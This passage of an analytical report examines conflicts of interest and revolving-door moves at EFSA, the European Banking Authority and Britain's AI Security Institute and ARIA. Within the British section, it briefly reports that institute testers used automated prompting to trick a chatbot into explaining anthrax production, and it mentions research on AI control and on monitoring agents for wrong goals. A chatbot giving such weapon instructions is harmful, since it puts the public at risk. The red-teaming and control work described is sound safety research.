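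The auditors compared rules and paperwork and deliberately did not judge individual conflicts, so their report offers no evidence on whether any opinion was biased. They finished their fieldwork in October 2011, two months before EFSA adopted its new policy. EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court* quotes EFSA's reply that many of the recommendations were already part of its working processes.

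### Counting conflicts on the panels

The campaigners' first count covered only the food additives panel. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Exposed*, published in June 2011, reported that 11 of the panel's 20 experts had a conflict of interest under the OECD's definition, and that four had not declared their work with ILSI. The European Medicines Agency's new rules, which the report also applied to the panel, would have disqualified only four of the 20.

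A much larger count followed after EFSA had renewed eight of its ten panels under the new policy and turned away 85 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Unhappy meal. The European Food Safety Authority's independence problem* (2013) examined 849 interests declared by 209 experts and classed 460 as conflicts. It found that 122 experts, or 58 per cent (the group later said 59), had at least one conflict, including 17 of the 20 on the nutrition panel.

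The renewed panels did no better than the two that EFSA had yet to renew. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a sign that the new rules were not working. But EFSA's rules covered interests related to a panel's own subject, while the count included ties to any industry that EFSA dealt with, so the rules could have removed many of the closest conflicts without changing the total much.

Sue Davies, then chair of the management board, replied that the board considered EFSA's policy robust and greatly valued its experts. According to the Food Packaging Forum, she still advised EFSA to consider the group's conclusions carefully and thought only the European Commission could deal with some of the problems.

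In the 2017 count, which was simpler than the earlier one and covered only financial interests, 46 per cent of 211 experts had conflicts. A direct interest meant that a company regulated by EFSA had paid the expert or the expert's research team in the past five years, or that the expert owned shares in one. An indirect interest usually meant a position in an organisation that got more than 20 per cent of its funding from such companies. Ordinary membership of a scientific society with industry sponsors did not count, except for industry-driven groups such as ILSI.

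The shares Corporate Europe Observatory first published did not match its headline figure. It reported that 26.5 per cent of experts had a direct interest, 30.3 per cent an indirect one and more than 16 per cent both. Adding the first two shares and subtracting the third, to avoid counting experts with both kinds of interest twice, gives at most 41 per cent. The group then corrected the overlap to 10.9 per cent, which gives 45.9 per cent and matches the headline. Of the 97 experts with at least one interest, 56 had a direct interest and 64 an indirect one, including 23 who had both.

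The share is therefore 27 per cent if only payments to experts or their teams count, and 46 per cent if working for a partly industry-funded institute counts equally. Neither figure reflects the size of the payments, so a small consultancy fee counts the same as a grant that keeps a laboratory open.

The fall from 58 to 46 per cent is hard to interpret. EFSA may have chosen more independent people, but Corporate Europe Observatory noted that experts might also have left more out of their declarations, and that it could classify fewer cases than before. The group had downloaded the declarations in December 2015, so the data were 18 months old when the count appeared.

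Just over half of the experts had served on the previous panels. Of those reappointed, 59 per cent had had a conflict in the 2013 count, almost exactly the share among all the experts at that time. EFSA apparently neither avoided nor favoured experts with conflicts when it decided whom to keep.

### Why the definition matters so much

The table applies three standards to an invented panel of ten experts on food additives. The first is Corporate Europe Observatory's 2017 definition. The second is the two-year cooling-off period that the European Parliament asked for in the same year, which would cover all material interests in companies whose products EFSA assesses and in organisations those companies fund. The third is the policy EFSA adopted. Interests are current unless the table gives a date.

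| Invented expert | Campaigners' definition | Parliament's proposal | EFSA's 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts with no industry ties | No conflict | Allowed | Allowed |
| Consultant to a sweetener maker | Conflict | Barred | Barred |
| Gets 40% of research money on additives from a sweetener maker | Conflict | Barred | Barred |
| Gets 10% of research money on additives from a sweetener maker | Conflict | Barred | Allowed |
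| Has a research grant from a pesticide company | Conflict | Barred | Allowed |
| Advises a dairy institute that gets 30% of its income from dairy companies | Conflict | Barred | Allowed |
| Was a consultant to a sweetener maker until four years ago | Conflict | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Share with a conflict or barred** | **60%** | **50%** | **20%** |

The campaigners and EFSA disagree about four of these ten people. Two of the disputed ties, the pesticide grant and the dairy institute, are unrelated to additives. Corporate Europe Observatory called EFSA's practice of ignoring such ties the biggest loophole in its rules.

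There are reasonable arguments for and against treating industry ties outside a panel's subject as conflicts of interest. A pesticide company's grant gives a scientist no obvious motive to favour another company's sweetener. But some companies have products before several panels, and a laboratory that depends on industry money has reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory argued that influence usually comes through long relationships, until experts find it natural to "think industry". On this view, which resembles Kwak's account of bank regulators, ties outside a panel's subject are more important than they would be if favours were the main concern.

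### The rules of 2012 and 2017

The policy that took effect in 2012 kept employees of food companies off the panels and assessed most other interests in relation to the panel's subject. From 2014 the Parliament demanded a two-year cooling-off period for all interests in the food industry. EFSA refused, saying that its rules avoided conflicts and still let it attract the experts it needed.

In June 2017 EFSA's board adopted a policy with a two-year cooling-off period, limited to the panel's subject. Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023), an outside review commissioned by EFSA, describes how the rules work.

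| Expert's interest | Rule for an ordinary panel member | Judged against |
|---|---|---|
| Job with, or shares in, an affected company | Barred | All of EFSA's work |
| Consultancy, management or advisory role | Barred until two years after it ends | The panel's subject |
| Private research funding | Allowed up to 25% of the expert's relevant research budget | The panel's subject |
| Work for a public institution in the public interest | Allowed, unless the expert also has a role in deciding how to manage the risk | The panel's subject |

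Chairs and vice-chairs must wait five years after working for an affected company or holding shares in one. In 2018 the Parliament said the policy was still too narrow, and in 2020 it called on EFSA to abolish the 25 per cent allowance.

The allowance was also confusing. If three companies each provide 10 per cent of the funding for a scientist's research on additives, the total exceeds the limit, but no single project does. According to Economisti Associati, the detailed rules clearly require experts to add the sums together, whereas the declaration form covers each project separately.

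EFSA relies heavily on experts to declare their interests truthfully. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one panel member lost her place in 2014 after a specialist website, not EFSA, discovered that she had not declared €50,000 from a food company. EFSA now checks a sample of 30 declarations twice a year, half of them from contractors and grant recipients. The checks found six serious omissions between 2018 and 2022. Staff mostly compare the declaration with the person's CV and do not search the internet, so someone who leaves a payment out of both documents will probably escape notice. Economisti Associati suggested paying outside investigators to do more thorough checks.

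EFSA requires academics to declare their own funding but not their university's dealings with industry. In January 2015 the Ombudsman criticised EFSA for not asking about universities' contracts with companies. About half of the people Economisti Associati surveyed favoured requiring experts to declare such ties, but a scientist at a large university may have no practical way of learning of them.

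The 2017 policy did little about departures. By 2023 EFSA had not published criteria for which jobs former staff could take. For two years after leaving, board members had to report relevant new work, but some had apparently not done so, and EFSA could not stop them from accepting a job. Panel members had no duty to report anything after they left. An expert who joined a food company simply could not return until the cooling-off period had passed.

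### Whether experts' interests changed the opinions

These counts measure ties. They don't show whether panels with many conflicted experts reached different opinions from panels with few, or how individual experts argued. The auditors examined procedures, the Ombudsman examined how EFSA handled a departure, and Economisti Associati asked people for their impressions, but none of them tested whether an expert's interests had changed an opinion.

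Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that research has clearly shown that financial conflicts of interest measurably affect conclusions. It cited a medical journal article by Harvey Fineberg, who had led the review of WHO's handling of swine flu. Such general findings are a good reason for caution when choosing experts, but they cannot establish that a particular EFSA opinion was wrong.

A dispute over titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, illustrates the gap. In September 2016 EFSA concluded that the available data did not indicate a health concern. A French television documentary later showed that half of the working group that drafted the opinion had spoken at, helped organise or attended an ILSI symposium on food packaging. It also criticised the opinion for not assessing very small particles of the colouring. The ILSI ties and the alleged scientific flaw both deserve attention, but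 the documentary's evidence, as Corporate Europe Observatory summarises it, does not connect them, and experts with no link to ILSI might have made the same choice.

EFSA's panels adopt opinions as a group, so a comparison of individual officials like the one at the US patent office would not work. Researchers could instead compare EFSA's conclusions with those of other agencies that assessed the same substance, or ask independent scientists to reassess old cases without knowing who was on the panel. Every panel works largely from company studies, whatever its members' interests, and researchers would have to allow for this.

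### What exclusion did to recruitment

Economisti Associati concluded that EFSA had a robust system and that its reputation for independence had improved substantially since 2017. It also found that recruiting qualified experts had become harder, particularly in fields where companies pay for most of the research. Several people with long experience of EFSA told the reviewers that the rules had excluded experts of great value to the panels. Some eminent scientists may also stay away because they do not want EFSA to say publicly that they have a conflict of interest.

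The best numerical evidence concerns hearing experts, whom EFSA invites to share knowledge with a working group. They may have conflicts of interest, but they cannot vote, draft the opinion or join the group's deliberations. Their share of all declarations rose from 4.5 per cent in 2018 to 10.8 per cent by 2022. The rise would make sense if EFSA could no longer appoint some people as full members, but without figures from before 2018 it is impossible to know how much of it the new policy caused.

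EFSA can also waive the rules for someone it cannot replace. It did so fewer than 12 times a year between 2018 and 2022, in about 0.3 per cent of the cases it screened, and the number fell over that period. Either EFSA could usually manage without these people as full members, or it was reluctant to risk criticism for granting waivers.

In the survey of EFSA's network, 46 per cent saw a high or moderate risk that the policy would keep prominent experts away, and 39 per cent saw limited or no risk. Most of those who felt able to judge said the quality of EFSA's work had improved. However, only 7 per cent of the people and organisations contacted responded in full. The survey was also aimed at people already involved with EFSA rather than scientists whom the rules had excluded, who could have said most about the policy's drawbacks.

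Other obstacles to recruitment are unrelated to conflicts of interest. In 2017 EFSA paid panel members €385 for each day of meetings, plus expenses. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, national food agencies were increasingly reluctant to lend their staff. Young scientists need to publish, but they could not use the confidential company data they spent their time assessing. Better pay and more open data might attract new experts without relaxing any rule.

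Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted to keep access to industry's knowledge. Like Barbara Mintzes in the WHO dispute, it proposed hearing from experts with ties to companies but leaving the discussion and drafting to others. This would work best where a specialist can explain what they know in a single session, and less well where the panel needs that person to spot a weakness in a long study during the discussion.

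Economisti Associati warned that judging experts' every interest against all of EFSA's work, as the Parliament wanted, would severely reduce the supply of experts. It preferred stricter checks on controversial subjects and lighter ones elsewhere. This is sensible in principle, since EFSA applies rules designed for disputes over pesticides and genetically modified crops to subjects that have never caused trouble. But somebody would have to decide in advance which subjects were controversial, and companies would have an interest in that decision.

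EFSA has also begun paying national food-safety organisations to do more of its work. Its spending on outsourcing, much of it in grants to these organisations, rose from €8–9 million in 2019 to nearly €35 million in 2022. The organisations can now draft risk assessments that EFSA's own working groups would once have written. Their experts do not have to observe the two-year cooling-off period, and EFSA does not publish their declarations. A scientist barred from a working group because of a recent consultancy could therefore help write the same kind of draft at a national institute.

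These organisations may also have a national interest in the result. The 2017 policy does not explicitly mention pressure from governments. Economisti Associati recommended that EFSA add it but doubted that EFSA could screen for such pressure objectively.

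## The European Banking Authority: a director who left to lead a bank lobby group

EFSA had no record of considering Suzy Renckens's move to Syngenta until campaigners asked about it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) spent six weeks in 2019 considering its executive director's next job and approved it with many conditions. The European Ombudsman still found maladministration because she thought the EBA should have forbidden the move.

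### What the executive director knew

The EU set up the EBA in 2011, after the financial crisis exposed serious failings in bank supervision. The EBA drafts technical standards and guidelines that add detail to EU banking law, and runs stress tests to see whether large banks could survive a severe shock. Representatives of the 27 national banking supervisors vote on its main decisions through its Board of Supervisors.

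Adam Farkas became executive director in April 2011. He managed the staff and attended the board's meetings but had no vote. According to Portfolio's *Hungary's Ádám Farkas steps down as Executive Director* (2019), he had previously worked at Hungary's central bank, run two commercial banks and chaired the country's financial supervisor.

His new employer was the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group whose members are mainly large multinational banks. Jones (2019) wrote in *European banking lobby faces backlash over hiring regulator as CEO* that Farkas would bring it "intimate knowledge of regulatory thinking". Farkas had worked on how the EU would apply Basel III, a set of international minimum standards for banks, and had sat on the boards of the EU's securities and insurance authorities. Reuters pointed out that the stress tests also gave the EBA commercially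 sensitive information about leading lenders.

AFME could benefit from all this without seeing a confidential document. A chief executive who remembered which objections had worried supervisors, and which they had dismissed, could plan its campaigns around that knowledge.

### From the recruiter's call to the last day

The table follows the timeline that the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, compiled from the EBA's documents.

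| Date | What happened | Farkas's role at the EBA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2019 | A recruiter contacted him for AFME | All his usual duties |
| May to July | AFME interviewed him | All his usual duties |
| 29 July | AFME offered him the job | All his usual duties |
| 1–2 August | He told the EBA's chair, then resigned in writing and asked permission to join AFME | On leave from 3 August |
| 26 August | He returned to work | Administrative work only |
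| 12 September | The Board of Supervisors approved the move with conditions | Administrative work only |
| 23 September | IT staff began restricting his access to information | Administrative work only |
| 31 October | He spent his last day in the office | Paid leave until 31 January 2020 |
| 1 February 2020 | He started at AFME | None |

Farkas kept the talks to himself for three and a half months. He had recently recused himself from the selection of a new EBA chair because he was a candidate, but he did not recuse himself from anything because of AFME. In May he spoke at an AFME conference. In July, according to the EBA's *Reply to Ombudsman questions to the EBA*, he told AFME that he would pass two of its publications to colleagues, though the EBA found no email in which he did so.

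He also worked on the EU impact of Basel III during this period. The EBA told O'Reilly that Basel III was among the topics with potential for a conflict of interest, but also that its review of the board's agendas did not show that his duties could have caused a risk. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the agendas are poor evidence either way because they list what the board discussed, not how staff prepared the papers.

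Change Finance, a coalition of campaign groups, read the minutes of the EBA's Management Board and complained that Farkas had been prominent in discussions that mattered to AFME. An executive director would probably be prominent in such discussions in any year, and nobody identified a decision that changed because Farkas wanted the AFME job.

O'Reilly acknowledged that people find it awkward to tell an employer they are looking elsewhere, and that the EBA could not act before it knew. But she faulted how it handled his access to confidential information after that. An internal committee advised in August that Farkas should have no access to confidential information on policy or supervision, and staff stopped sending him such papers. However, IT staff did not restrict his access to the EBA's systems until 52 days after he resigned in writing. The EBA later conceded that he might have been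 able to access some stored information, although O'Reilly did not find that he had misused any.

The EBA said it already had procedures for cutting off other departing staff with potential conflicts. It therefore seems to have acted more slowly with its most senior manager than with more junior staff. It kept him on administrative work until the end of October partly because it had just moved from London to Paris and its chair had only arrived in May.

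### The one-year bar and the EBA's conditions

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, the two-year notification rule that covered Renckens, also allowed the EBA to forbid Farkas's move or attach conditions to it.

For the first year after senior staff leave, their former institution must also, in principle, bar them from lobbying its staff on behalf of an employer or client about matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. This does not stop them from joining a lobby group or lobbying other EU institutions.

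The EBA went further with Farkas:

- For two years he could not lobby EBA staff or contact them professionally.
- For 18 months he could not help AFME or its members with topics directly linked to his last three years of work.
- He could never disclose or exploit confidential information from his time at the EBA.

The head of the European Commission's finance department had asked for "the strictest approach possible" and thought the restriction on topics should in principle last two years. The EBA chose 18 months because Farkas was also serving six months' notice, so the restriction ended about two years after he resigned.

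Change Finance complained to the Ombudsman in November 2019. On 16 January 2020 the European Parliament adopted its *Resolution on institutions and bodies of the Economic and Monetary Union*, which described the restrictions as relatively light and called on the EBA to review its decision. Parliament also suggested that EU politicians and officials avoid contact with Farkas for two years, and asked the staff who issue passes to its buildings to consider refusing him one. The suggestions addressed a gap in the EBA's ban on contact, which covered only its own staff.

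Farkas started at AFME two weeks later. That month the EBA added checks on indirect lobbying. AFME and Farkas had to confirm every six months that he had kept away from the restricted topics. An EBA director had to approve any meeting with AFME in advance, and AFME had to state how much Farkas had helped to prepare for it.

### Whether the EBA should have forbidden the move

O'Reilly published her findings in May 2020. She wrote that if this move did not justify a ban, no move would. It was too late to stop Farkas, who had already acted on the EBA's permission. For future cases, she recommended that the EBA forbid such moves where necessary, for example for two years, publish criteria for doing so, and cut off access to confidential information as soon as it knows that someone is leaving.

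The EBA based its defence on the right to work, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. It argued that the law allowed a ban only if nothing milder would protect its interests. O'Reilly agreed with that test, but she and the EBA disagreed about whether the conditions were enough to protect those interests.

The EBA also stressed that Farkas had no vote on its rules and did not usually contribute to the board's policy discussions. This helps to answer the charge that he could have favoured AFME while in office, but it does not address O'Reilly's main concerns about his new job, which were his inside knowledge and his contacts.

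The larger difficulty for the EBA was its own definition of lobbying, which included managing or advising people who lobby. A lobby group's chief executive would normally do both. The conditions required Farkas to stay out of AFME's dealings with the EBA for two years, and out of AFME's work on Basel III and other subjects for 18 months. Transparency International EU found it hard to believe that he could do the job without lobbying the EU directly or indirectly. AFME had other business and may have been willing to wait for his full services, but the conditions barred him from a central part of his new job.

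They were also hard to enforce. The EBA could record who attended a meeting, but it had to take AFME's word for what Farkas had said to colleagues beforehand. O'Reilly added that Farkas could not forget confidential information, which might influence his decisions even if he never disclosed it.

Some of her objections also apply to a ban. She argued that his contacts would still be useful after the two-year restriction on lobbying ended, but the same would be true after a two-year ban. Her appeal to public trust is even weaker. If public unease were enough to justify a ban, an official's right to take a job would depend on how much attention the move attracted.

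A ban's main advantage is that outsiders can easily see a breach. Anyone can find out who runs AFME, but few people can know whether its chief executive has commented on a draft. Change Finance also pointed out that a ban would have kept Farkas from only one job. O'Reilly had the better argument in this case, because the post was so closely tied to lobbying Farkas's former employer. That argument is less persuasive for a junior specialist whose new employer could easily give them other work.

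O'Reilly also said that the EBA had "risked perpetuating one of the core regulatory problems it was created to fix", according to The Parliament Magazine's *EBA risked perpetuating one of the core regulatory problems*. Her inquiry supports concern about the EBA's closeness to banks, but it did not examine whether the EBA's rules had become more favourable to them.

The EBA soon made a decision that was hard to reconcile with its defence. In April 2020 Farkas notified it that he would take an unpaid board seat at TheCityUK, which represents Britain's financial industry. The European Banking Authority's *Cases assessed regarding former senior staff members* records that the Board of Supervisors barred him from the seat until February 2022. Yet he could still run a European bank lobby. The ban was easier to justify as proportionate than a ban on a full-time job, because losing an unpaid seat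 harmed him much less, but the seat probably posed less risk too.

### What the EBA changed

The EBA accepted all three recommendations. Its reply to O'Reilly, *Complaint 2168/2019/KR* (2020), contains guidelines under which a departing chair or executive director may face a ban of 12 to 24 months on joining a bank or a lobby group that deals with the EBA. Directors and advisers may face a ban of six to 12 months. A ban would not normally last longer than half the person's time at the EBA, so someone who left after a year would usually wait six months at most.

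Time spent away from sensitive work during a notice period can count towards the ban. Farkas spent about five months away from such work, so under the new guidelines he might have had to wait as little as seven months or as long as two years after leaving. The EBA still decides case by case. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR* noted Change Finance's fear that the EBA would continue to put the right to work first.

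The EBA now suspends access to confidential information as soon as it learns of a move that could cause a conflict of interest. It also expects staff to contact its ethics team at the first interview for such a job. The rule still depends on staff disclosing their plans, but the EBA's representatives told the European Ombudsman (2026) that early notice can benefit the employee, because a suspension that starts sooner can shorten the wait after leaving.

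The European Central Bank compensates staff whom it bars from taking a job, but the Staff Regulations do not allow the EBA to do the same. A long ban could therefore be expensive for anyone without savings or another offer, and may discourage some people from joining the EBA.

### Whether EU bodies have barred similar moves since

The EBA has had few chances to use its new powers on senior staff. Figures in the European Banking Authority's *Occupational activities after leaving the EBA* add up to 67 notifications from departing staff between 2020 and 2025. Thirteen people were joining the private sector and 38 were joining another EU institution. Eight cases needed measures against a conflict of interest. Only one person at director level or above left for the private sector, in 2024, and nobody at any level did in 2025.

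The best evidence for other agencies comes from the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with 'revolving door' cases* (2026). The Ombudsman looked at 15 agencies and inspected a sample of their files from January 2023 to June 2025. Of 34 notifications from former staff, about half concerned private-sector jobs, and agencies rejected only one, from a person who wanted to join a company that had a contract with the agency. The Ombudsman also described a ten-month ban, starting from the day the employee last had access to sensitive information.

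These cases show that agencies sometimes use their power to forbid a job. But the Ombudsman withheld the names and posts, so it is impossible to tell whether either person was as senior as Farkas. These records contain no published case since 2020 of an EU agency stopping its head from taking a full-time job at a lobby group. Low rejection rates are also hard to interpret, since people may not apply for jobs they expect their agency to refuse.

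Enforcement is still weak. Only four of the 15 agencies, including the EBA and EFSA, had rules for monitoring whether former staff kept to their conditions. The EBA asks new employers to confirm that they will comply, sends former staff a reminder after a year and relies on their old managers to report changes. These checks might reveal a new job, but they would probably miss private advice to a colleague.

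The EBA has even less control over the members of its Board of Supervisors, who vote on its rules, than over its executive director, who has no vote. Board members work for national authorities, and a 2019 change to EU law removed the provision that had applied Article 16 to them. The EBA can ban its staff from contact with a former board member, but it can only recommend that the national authority restrict the person's new job. Its representatives said the risk is lower because the board normally sees no data on individual banks and its policies soon become public.

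### How common such careers are

Moves between the public and private sectors, like those in Farkas's career, are common among senior EU financial regulators. *In and out of revolving doors in European Union financial regulatory authorities* (Chalmers, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues, 2021) examines the careers of senior regulators at the EBA and its sister authorities for securities and insurance. According to King's College London's *Why 'revolving door' in top financial sector jobs* (2021), the sample contained 192 people as of May 2018. About 85 per cent had moved between the public and private sectors at least once, and about 40 per cent at least twice. Farkas had already moved between the sectors twice before he joined AFME.

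The study compared people who had never moved between sectors with those who had moved repeatedly. People with experience in finance tended to move more often, and those with experience in other industries less often. The frequent movers were mostly people who worked on law, policy and government affairs, rather than traders or sales managers. Chalmers and his co-authors argue that this experience is useful to a regulator. A lobby group would also want to hire people with it, so the finding is more reassuring about those who join a regulator from industry than about those who leave one for industry.

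A sample of people in post on one date cannot show how many later left for industry, and career histories cannot show whether anyone's decisions changed. The 85 per cent figure also depends on a broad definition of a move. *Financial regulators and the private sector* (Vassalos, 2018) counted only links with the financial industry, and found them for one-third of top officials in the Commission's finance department between 2008 and 2017.

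Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) studied the national authorities whose representatives vote at the EBA and found that around a third of the executive directors on their boards had worked in finance. Banks' share prices rose when a former banker joined their supervisor's board and fell when the new director had no background in finance. Before the EU created a single supervisor for the euro area's largest banks, banks held less regulatory capital and grew faster where former financiers sat on the supervisor's board. This is consistent with lenient supervision, though governments that already favoured lighter rules may have been more likely to appoint bankers.

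## Britain: advisers and testers who moved between government and AI companies

Unlike Adam Farkas, who resigned from the EBA before he went to work for a bank lobby group, Matt Clifford planned to hold his public and private posts at the same time. In September 2026, with officials' agreement, he joined Anthropic while still chairing a British agency that funds research. He resigned from the agency within days of the announcement. His is the best-documented move between the British government and an AI company, but he did not test AI models for the government, and far less information exists about the people who do.

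### A testing institute and a research funder

The AI Security Institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The institute tells companies about the problems it finds so that they can fix them. It has no regulatory power, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily.

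In May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for high-risk science, from neurotechnology to climate research. Much of this research involves AI, so a frontier lab could be ARIA's partner or a competitor of the companies it funds, though ARIA does not test or regulate AI models. Clifford became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister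 on AI until 2025.

### The Matt Clifford case

The science minister, McDonald (2026), described the events in a letter of 18 September to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. They assessed whether he could stay at ARIA under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic was to gain no advantage from information he had obtained as chair.

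Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. On 6 September he decided to leave ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. McDonald's letter does not include the date when Anthropic first approached Clifford. The date of the first approach was also missing in Suzy Renckens's case.

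The government held that Clifford could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of the relevant decisions. Anthropic argued that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on purchasing and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). This argument has the same weakness as the EBA's point that Farkas had no vote, because a chair still learns about the agency's plans and the companies it deals with.

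In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, Onwurah called Clifford's plan to stay at ARIA "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald described the safeguards in some detail but did not publish the assessment or answer the question about recusal.

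Clifford clearly had a conflict of interest, and the dispute was over whether recusal could manage it. Critics had a good argument that it could not. Darling (2026) pointed out in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. The chair could learn this in a meeting with no apparent connection to Anthropic, where he would have no reason to recuse himself.

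Darling's other main complaint was that British AI companies would have to compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official who mattered. Clifford's resignation did not address this. Darling also cited an investigation that found an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. That might justify examining ARIA's choices, but it does not connect them to Clifford's new job. Neither Darling nor Onwurah identified an ARIA decision that had favoured Anthropic.

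McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. (Darling wrote that this period would last six months, but it was two.) The conditions for the transition were more detailed than those McDonald described for August:

- Clifford had to recuse himself from decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
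- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- Clifford could not use the chair to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of the safeguards.

The bar on partnerships was the easiest of these to enforce, because it did not depend on what Clifford said or remembered. It also prevented ARIA from working with a leading AI company for two months because of its chair's other job.

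People disagree about whether Clifford left freely. Stan noted that The Guardian had described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since public criticism can make a post untenable without anyone asking the holder to resign. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but also asked officials for options to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest.

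Clifford was an adviser and the chair of ARIA, a research funder, so he did not evaluate models. His interest in Anthropic could have affected ARIA's grants, partnerships and priorities. His case is useful evidence of how the British government handles a conflict of interest it knows about, but not of whether a tester would be lenient with a future employer.

### The investor who chairs the testing institute

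Ian Hogarth's conflict of interest bore more directly on the testing of models. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and in June 2023 he began chairing the government taskforce that later became the institute. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he held shares in four companies within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from those in Stability AI.

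Hogarth and the department's permanent secretary agreed that he would sell his holdings at their June 2023 price rather than the market price on the day of sale, so he would not profit from any rise in the companies' value while he was chair. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, so selling probably cost him a great deal of money.

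Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, and agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. This relies on recusal, as Clifford's arrangement did, but selling his shares removed Hogarth's largest conflict. Clifford had also sold shares in an AI company, Faculty, while he was advising the government, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). Clifford's conflict at ARIA came from a job rather than shares, so the only choices were to restrict his work as chair or have him give up one of the posts.

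### Where testers came from and where they went

The institute has recruited several of its leaders from frontier labs. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the institute as a research director in April 2024. He later became its chief scientist.

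Former company staff may arrive with a critical view of the industry. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that market forces put constant pressure on AI companies to choose speed over caution. He had also been uneasy that his safety work at these companies might speed up AI development. Someone who leaves for these reasons may be stricter than a colleague who has never worked in the industry.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving later recalled arriving at the institute convinced that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. After working there, he came to think this was wrong, and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". This is a rare first-hand example of the shared outlook that Kwak found hard to prove among bank regulators. Irving's mistake, as he saw it, concerned where research should happen, not whether a particular model was safe. Still, he had carried an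 assumption from industry into government without meaning to favour his old employer.

In his first few days, Irving also advised on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety pledges that Google and other AI companies made in May 2024. He had left Google DeepMind only the previous December. A one-year cooling-off period for recruits from industry would have kept him out of this work, but officials had asked for his help because they wanted to get the technical details right. There is no evidence on record that he weakened the text.

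In 2026 Irving announced he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a nonprofit to research alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and to keep advising the institute. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Neither returned to a frontier lab.

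Tomek Korbak has moved both from an AI company into government and back. According to his profile, *Tomek Korbak*, published by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, he worked on making models more honest at Anthropic before joining the British government's AI institute. There he studied AI control, which means preventing harm from a system that may not be trustworthy, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. He now works at OpenAI, where he monitors AI agents for signs that they are pursuing the wrong goals. The profile does not mention whether he ever tested an OpenAI model for the government, so it identifies no official decision to examine.

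Others move between the institute and the rest of government. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on AI and founded a technology company, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

Nobody appears to have published how many people have left the institute or how many of them joined AI companies. Individual profiles are a poor substitute, because people who moved to a famous company are much easier to find than those who went somewhere obscure.

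It is also hard to judge whether the prospect of a job has affected any tests, because the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot check whether a tester was gentler with the company that later hired them. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, which counts a little against the idea that testers are generally lenient. Members of a red team, who try to break a model's safeguards, can impress a future employer by succeeding, much as SEC lawyers could by winning large penalties.

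### The rules for departing officials

Britain's business appointment rules apply to civil servants who want to take a job after leaving government. They are meant to stop officials from being swayed by the hope of a job, exploiting their contacts or giving a new employer inside information. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* covers every grade, including people on fixed-term contracts. Senior civil servants must follow the rules for two years after they leave, and more junior staff normally for one.

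Most people need to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The government can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a waiting period of up to two years. It can also consider paying someone during the wait, which the EBA may not do.

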